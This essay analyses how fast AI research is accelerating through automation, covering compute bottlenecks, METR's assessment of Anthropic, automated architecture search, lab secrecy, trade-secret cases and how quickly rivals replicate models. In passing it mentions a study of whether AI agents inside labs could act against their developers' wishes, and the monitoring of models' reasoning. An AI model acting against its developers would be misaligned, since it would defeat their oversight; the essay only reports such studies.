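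log 380 / log 10 ≈ 2.58

Now suppose the largest training run grew 1,000-fold in the same period and a useful experiment had to grow with it. Each experiment takes 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. Each researcher gets 380/1,000 as many experiments, a 2.6-fold drop. Labs hardly cut back on experiments when the price rose a hundredfold, and σ is now

log 2.6 / log 100 ≈ 0.21

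The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Small experiments can be enough for a project like FlashAttention, where researchers can check whether a faster program gives the same output. Architecture research is more likely to need large experiments, because the main doubt is usually whether a gain will survive at the largest scale.

But neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported one-third ratio from 2024 to every lab in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

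### Gains that appear only at scale

Most of the measured progress in pre-training came from a few methods whose advantage grew as training runs grew. Epoch AI argues that forecasts of very fast progress by automated researchers ignore this and give research effort too much of the credit. If that is right, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make less progress than history suggests, even if more research effort could make up for fewer experiments.

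Forethought describes new ideas as lying in a set of pools that open up one after another as available compute grows. More compute also makes the ideas in each pool easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so researchers would need little skill to notice the improvement. On this view, a lab that buys more chips also improves its chance of finding a new architecture.

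The first of three main replies is that researchers can learn to predict large-scale results from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the frontier size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one frontier-size run. Labs put a lot of work into this. Ted Moskovitz, who heads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, explains in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute. But a fixed thousandfold reduction doesn't help for long if the frontier keeps growing. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, and predictions from small runs get worse as the gap widens.

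The second reply is that better data may not depend on scale in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that automated researchers could make fast progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This seems plausible because much of the progress since 2019 came from data, but better tasks would improve transformers rather than replace them.

The third reply is that nobody has tried most possible designs. Some might scale much better than the transformer, or help a great deal at every size. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects such designs are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. But Ho grants that a huge number of brilliant automated researchers might succeed. Although Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, Ho still gives a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating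 AI research.

### AI researchers at Anthropic

AI is already adding research effort much faster than companies can hire. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

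The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. It may not apply to messier work without clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

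If progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that, because they are only one input. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast.
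2. Finding better methods takes both effort and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, effort has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. After several months of this, they may need about a tenfold speed-up to keep the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

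Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from code instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job, the formula with σ = 1 gives a speed-up of √8, or 2.8 times. Some of the new code is probably wordier or less useful, so Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Kwa then uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for overall research speed:

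speed = effort^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, a 2.5-fold increase in effort makes research 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold increase in effort. If compute triples in a year, as Kwa thinks it is, that alone makes research 1.6 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this last effect to object to METR's estimate, arguing that a lab whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve the objection, because compute for testing ideas is budgeted separately.

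The choice between 80% and less than half also matters for σ. If effort and compute had to grow in nearly fixed proportions, speeding up researchers without adding chips would have had little effect. METR's result is therefore good evidence that researchers can partly replace experiments only if AI help was the main cause. If experiment compute grew too, the result fits fixed proportions quite well. Cotra, Kwa and Tadepalli all use formulas with σ = 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but none of them measured σ.

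AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute for running models as a possible bottleneck, separate from experiments. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Chips running AI researchers aren't available for experiments, so past some point adding more AI researchers would slow a lab's research.

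The tasks that AI can't yet do may hold research back as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that depend on one another. In this model, a more efficient AI gets more work out of each chip, while a more capable one also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, which leaves most of it to people (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

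### Limits on working in parallel

A lab with a million AI researchers and plenty of chips would still have to wait for experimental results. Trammell (2026) gives two reasons in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. Experiments contain steps that must happen in sequence, and more chips let a lab run more experiments at once without making each one finish sooner. For example, if a large test of an architecture takes three months and each new version depends on the results of the last, four versions take a year, however many researchers the lab has.

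Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn. Copies of one model may be bad at this because they share biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics could have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. In other ways, AIs are easier to coordinate than human researchers, since a new copy can start with everything the others have learned.

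Trammell leaves open whether these limits will stop progress from accelerating. If ways of organising parallel work improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, there is no slowdown. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation raises the speed of progress once, without continued acceleration. Nobody knows which of these applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

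These limits probably affect architecture research more than most other AI research. An agent can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take weeks to find out whether a new kind of layer keeps its advantage in a large model.

### Architectures designed by machines

Researchers have used programs to design network architectures for about a decade, at first with much trial and error. In 2016 Google researchers trained a program to propose image-recognition networks. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs running at once, and the best design roughly matched the best human ones of the time.

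A later automated architecture search at Google produced Primer (2021), a modified transformer. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched an ordinary transformer's performance with about a third of the training compute. Most of the gain came from two small changes. One was squaring the output of the activation function, which Nvidia's Nemotron models now do. Automated search succeeded here, though it found a tweak to the transformer rather than a new architecture.

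Language models can now propose designs and explain why they might work, so the search doesn't have to be blind. In 2025 a system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours and reported 106 new linear-attention designs that did slightly better than existing ones such as Gated DeltaNet. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the search would cost about $40,000. But the models it tested had at most a few hundred million parameters, and picking the best of many designs makes small gains look larger than they are. The new designs would still need the same expensive tests as designs made by people.

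AI has done better at improving code. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%, a modest saving that applies to very large training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude is given code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

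In another Anthropic experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

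None of these systems has produced a successor to the transformer. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well, while ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. It also says today's progress could stall if a new architecture is needed.

### Why mathematics is different

AI now solves major open problems in mathematics, including some that people had failed to solve for decades. A mathematician with an idea for a proof does not have to run an experiment. A computer can check a fully formal proof step by step, usually for very little money, and the result is final. A theorem about all whole numbers holds however large the numbers get. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works.

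Some questions in architecture research can be settled by proof. A proof can show, for example, that a transformer of fixed depth can't track an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or that a faster program computes the same attention as the original. AI should be very good at such problems, so faster programs and proofs of what a design can express may soon become easy to produce.

But a proof that a network can represent some computation doesn't show that the network will learn it in training, or that learning it will help with ordinary text. Hybrids that could do the swaps scored no better on general tests than hybrids that couldn't. To choose between architectures without large experiments, researchers would need a theory that predicts k from a description of the design and the data, and no existing theory does this accurately enough. If AI found such a theory, researchers could compare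 thousands of architectures without training them, then run experiments on only the best few.

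## Can a company keep an AI discovery secret?

A lab that has paid for large tests of a new architecture won't want rivals to get the result for free. How well it can keep the discovery secret depends on what information it has to hide.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and asked for more government help against industrial espionage. Speaking about algorithmic secrets, he said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets and thought they might be succeeding.

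Amodei didn't explain the figure, but it is plausible. If a training run costs $1 billion, a change that cuts its compute by 10% saves $100 million. Some useful changes are also very short. Squaring the output of the activation function, one of the two changes behind most of Primer's gain, takes a single line of code, so an engineer could memorise it and leave without taking any files.

A lab also has to tell people about an idea before it can use it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of letting it slip in any month (an invented figure). The chance that it survives for t months among n people is

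(1 − 0.001)^(n·t)

The chance that nobody leaks the idea within a year is then 89% for ten people and 9% for 200. A small research group can keep an idea secret while testing it, but the risk of a leak rises when the idea goes into a product that hundreds of people work on.

### What a rival still needs

Practical know-how is harder to pass on. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) recounts a podcast in which Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, explained why. Small experiments can mislead, and a lab can't repeat its largest training run many times, so a group of experts has to judge from one result which changes helped. Each expert knows only part of what the group knows, so a single leak gives a rival much less than the whole.

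Trained weights are large files that someone can copy exactly. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, over a billion times as much as five lines of code. If a lab limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to one megabyte per second, copying them takes almost six days, which gives the lab time to notice. But weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

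Stolen weights would reveal most of a new architecture, because the sizes and arrangement of the matrices follow from the design, but not the training data, practice tasks or failed experiments. A thief could run and fine-tune the model but would struggle to build its successor.

Hardware advances are the hardest for competitors to use. Anyone who buys a chip can take it apart, but making a copy requires factories, machines and suppliers. Amodei told the CFR audience that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and that the gap might take ten or twenty years to close. He was arguing for export controls, so he had a reason to stress how much they could achieve.

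| What the lab hides | Easiest way out | What a rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A short idea | A conversation | Chips to test it and use it |
| Practical know-how | Staff who change employer | A team, and time to adapt the methods |
| Trained weights | A copy of the files | Chips to run them, and a way to train a successor |
| A better chip | Design files, or the chip itself | Factories and specialised machines |

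A company that learns a rival's idea still has to do much of the work, even if the idea can be explained briefly. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, although they can copy from the leading labs. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

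### How discoveries get out

The transformer became public because Google published it. Google also built a chatbot called Meena, but executives declined to release it, citing risks to safety and fairness. According to Huxiu, Shazeer had predicted in an internal memo that such chatbots could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. He left in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. OpenAI got the architecture from Google's published work, but Google lost much of its lead because it didn't turn that work into a product of its own.

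Rumours can help rivals even when they contain no technical detail. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put effort into doing it too. A research director who heard that a competitor had successfully replaced attention would know which project to fund.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from how fast it runs. A chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so a faster service implies a lower limit on their number for the same hardware. Suppose a service generates 100 tokens per second for one user, one token at a time, in 8-bit precision. If it runs on a single H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, the model can have at most about 33 billion active parameters. If it runs on eight, the limit is 268 billion. Outsiders seldom know how many chips a company uses, so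 they learn more by comparing two of its models. Epoch AI judges from their speed that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from.

Outsiders can learn more by querying a model carefully. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public interface to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also learned the width of the models' vectors, but not how OpenAI had trained the models.

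Suppliers also learn some of what a company is working on. A firm that writes practice tasks for reinforcement learning knows which skills its customer wants to improve. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy almost half of the data supplier Scale AI, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale, and that AI companies feared exposing their research priorities to a rival. The owner of a rented data centre can probably see how much power a training run draws, but not the code.

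These leaks also help the companies that are ahead. Epoch AI points out that leading labs read the academic literature and copy from open-weight models, and that researchers move in both directions.

### Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Few researchers know more about architectures than Shazeer. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, Google also received non-exclusive rights to the technology of Character.AI, the company he had founded, which remained a separate business. The price suggests that Google valued him and his team very highly, though it doesn't show how much of the money was for the licence.

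On June 17, 2026, less than two years later, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, Dey and Cai (2026) reported in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its architecture research. He will work on both new architectures and further development of the transformer, according to 龙 in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*.

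In much of the world, a non-compete clause can keep a departing researcher from joining a competitor for a while. Google DeepMind has used these clauses for some staff in Britain, for up to a year, according to a 2025 Business Insider report. California, where Google and OpenAI are based, has refused to enforce them against ordinary employees since 1872, and a state law that took effect in 2024 extends this to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher in California can therefore leave one lab and start at its main rival the next day.

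Trade-secret law still applies after a researcher changes employers. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Shazeer may not give OpenAI Google's files or the confidential details of an unreleased model. But he may use his general skill and judgement, and OpenAI may use anything it discovers independently or works out from a public product. California's courts won't block a job merely because the new employee would struggle to avoid using a former employer's secrets.

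The boundary is especially hard to enforce for failed experiments. Suppose a researcher knows that a certain kind of layer stopped working at large scale in a former employer's tests. The law can protect that knowledge, but the researcher can save the new employer months of work just by not proposing the idea. No file changes hands, so the old employer would have great difficulty proving that the researcher had used the knowledge.

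### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to hold a rival responsible for what its former employees knew. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. On June 15 she dismissed the case again, without another chance to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) describes her reasoning. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and to questions OpenAI asked Li about his past projects. Lin considered such questions a routine part of hiring. If they counted as encouraging theft, she wrote, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about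 a candidate's past work".

The dispute centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted to learn about reinforcement learning methods used for Grok 4. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate case against him was still active in June. In July, xAI appealed the dismissal of its case against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

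The ruling concerned whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI, so it doesn't establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. In California courts, having a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* cites a 2010 decision to that effect and explains that courts won't infer use just because someone took a similar job at a competitor.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its trade secrets had been used. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls this one of the thorniest questions in such cases. Copied program code may contain recognisable passages, but a training method affects billions of parameters and leaves no line that an expert can point to. Another lab could also have found the same method independently. Experiment logs and internal messages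 would be better evidence, but a company normally can't demand them until its case survives a motion to dismiss.

### The Ding prosecution

The law is more effective when someone copies files. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number above 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) says the files included designs for Google's TPU chips and networking hardware, and software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents showed plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform.

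In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

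Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is not very reassuring for Google, since a disorganised thief kept copying files for a year. A trained spy might take less and leave fewer traces. The TPU designs would be little use without a factory able to make the chips, but some of the software might help a company that uses other hardware.

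### How much of OpenAI's reasoning method stayed secret?

OpenAI's work on reasoning models shows how a lab can lose part of a secret and keep the rest. Some of the techniques were public before the first leak. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. In May 2023, OpenAI published a method for judging each step of a mathematical solution rather than only the final answer.

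On November 22, 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q*. Outsiders learned the project's name and that the system could solve primary-school mathematics problems, but not how it worked. Many guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a method for searching through possible paths. A week later, Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which came close to confirming that the leak was real.

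In July 2024, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI document about a project by then called Strawberry. Its sources described a special stage of training after pre-training, and one of them compared it to STaR. A careful reader could have identified the general approach two months before the product appeared, but the details were a closely held secret even within OpenAI, according to Reuters.

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and confirmed the outline. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a long chain of reasoning, and OpenAI published graphs showing that its results improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason. This was probably more useful to rivals than any of the rumours, because it showed that the method worked and that more compute would improve the results.

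OpenAI kept the training recipe and most of the reasoning text secret. Users saw a summary of the reasoning, though the announcement included a few full examples. OpenAI's reasons included the users' experience, its competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of trouble. Hiding the text also made distillation harder, because a rival could not train directly on the model's full reasoning.

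OpenAI therefore kept the working details secret for nearly ten months after the first leak. But it could not sell the product without showing that the method worked, and rivals soon had reasoning models of their own. By March 2025 Amodei was describing the general method to the CFR audience. He credited OpenAI with the first innovations of this kind but said that Anthropic had made some too. He added, "without being too specific", that he thought extending the approach far beyond mathematics and programming would not be very difficult.

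### What labs publish now

Secrecy about architecture became normal before reasoning models existed. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, along with stricter internal review. One researcher there told the newspaper they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

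Labs still publish a lot of research, but they do so selectively. Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the whole field could benefit. He also said the work had no commercial value for about four years. A company gives up little by publishing such research, while a paper on a better attention layer could help a competitor within months.

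Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence from the published version of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Its agreement with METR let it remove non-public information, and Anthropic said the redactions were meant to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The agreement gave readers some protection by letting METR freely share its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another researcher might have read it differently.

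Redactions mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from a few noted exceptions. The difference may come from the subject rather than a general increase in secrecy. The earlier study looked at whether AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes, while the later one looked at how research was progressing, which is much closer to what competitors want to know.

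### Would tighter secrecy be better?

Companies have a reasonable commercial argument for secrecy. Labs spend billions of dollars on experiments, and they would have less reason to do so if competitors could use every result immediately. A lead may also help with safety, because a company that is well ahead can delay a release for more testing without falling behind, though it might not choose to.

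Secrecy can also limit misuse, and the case is strongest for weights. Anthropic's safety policy, as Amodei described it in 2025, requires stronger protection against theft once a model could let an unskilled person do work towards biological weapons that would otherwise require a PhD in virology. Whoever steals such a model can remove its safeguards and run it on rented chips. A stolen architecture is less immediately dangerous, since turning it into a powerful model takes resources that few criminals have. A government could have them, so the argument for keeping architectures secret applies better to espionage by states.

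But secrecy wastes research effort. If, hypothetically, five labs each spent $50 million finding out that the same design fails at large scale, they would spend $250 million to learn something they could all have learned from one published result. University researchers lose even more, because they can't afford to repeat the tests. Outsiders still don't know whether the best closed models are hybrids, which makes it harder to judge which architectures deserve more work.

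Secrecy also makes it harder to check what companies tell the public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

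The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close Anthropic was to its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which an outside reader could not have worked out from the August report.

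A company could publish how fast its research is moving and keep the methods behind it secret. That would protect most of what a competitor could copy and still let outsiders compare the company's progress with its own safety thresholds. However, rivals would learn from a sudden jump in speed that a new method exists, as they did from the first reports about Q*.

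## How quickly do rivals reproduce a discovery?

A rival that hears of a discovery still has to turn it into a working model. We can measure replication lag as the time it takes to get the same method working or to match the original model's scores. A lab may copy the method but get worse results because it has fewer chips, or match the scores by training on another model's answers without knowing how that model works. Outsiders see scores far more often than methods, so most figures for replication lag measure how long rivals took to match a capability.

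### AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It won the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020, and a small academic team came close to reproducing it within about seven months, as Anson Ho recounts for Epoch AI. The team knew some general facts about the architecture, including its use of attention, but not the exact design, the loss function or the training tricks. DeepMind published those on July 15, 2021, the same day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

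An outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture was enough to build a good copy, RoseTTAFold, but not one that matched its accuracy. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used around half as much training compute, which may explain some of the difference, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was also more efficient.

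OpenAI's o1 is a similar case involving a training method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times as much. The figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute.

Ho has also heard a rumour that Anthropic got reasoning to work within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first public model with extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of those five months turning the method into a product. The rumour is weak evidence, but such a gap is plausible because a product needs much more training and testing than a demonstration.

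DeepSeek made R1 by applying the new training to DeepSeek-V3, a base model it had released less than a month before R1. A lab copying a new architecture would usually lack this head start, because a new architecture normally needs another pre-training run.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Most estimates of the lag measure how much earlier the leading closed or American model reached the level of the best open-weight or Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its general index, which combines many benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) uses tests chosen by a US government evaluator, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

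| Measurement | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Chinese models, general index (Epoch AI) | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | From 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, government tests (NIST) | About 8 months | April 2026 |
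| Open-weight models, length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |

On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Among models that anyone can download, the best Chinese model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one.

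### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag between closed and open-weight models depends heavily on how ties are treated. Epoch AI's 2026 study counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better in more than 95% of resamplings of the benchmark data, which gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

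The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out about 100 days later. If no better open-weight model had appeared in between, the lag would have grown from 95 to about 195 days before falling to 64. The average over that period would be about 145 days, or nearly five months, although the lags at release were only about three and two months.

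The measured lag may depend most on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. The most likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public tests. However, some evaluators run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Several of the private benchmarks are also only partly private.

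Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability and about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

Chinese and open-weight models also have different histories, although the two groups now overlap heavily. Meta's Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, but no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That early gap raises the average lag for Chinese models.

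All of these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model becomes public. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. Open-weight labs also finish training some time before release, so we can't simply add these delays to the lag. But a closed lab could use a discovery for months before its rivals have anything to copy.

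### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis find that the time open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models has roughly halved with each era of language models. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use benchmarks suited to each era to time how long open-weight models took to match that era's first leading closed model. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released it. An updated R1 caught up with o1 in 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 caught up with Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

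Three eras are a small sample, and the last figure depends on which closed model marks the start of the era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2, the catch-up time fell by 29% from the previous era, not by half.

Even the figure for reasoning is open to dispute. Raschka says the original R1 matched a proprietary model released 130 days earlier, while Cloutier and colleagues put it 12.1 points behind o1 and don't count a match until the May 2025 update. The two comparisons use different tests, and the lag is nearly twice as long under the second.

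Matching the first model of an era is also easier than reaching the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Catching up has sometimes taken a lot of compute. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

In June 2026, Dborin showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* how badly such trends can mislead. A straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index reached zero on December 3. But the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months, so Dborin did not take the date seriously. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another index from the same firm.

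Other evidence on the trend is mixed. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On the 17 benchmarks, though, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The lag has probably shrunk since GPT-4, but the evidence doesn't show that it is heading towards zero.

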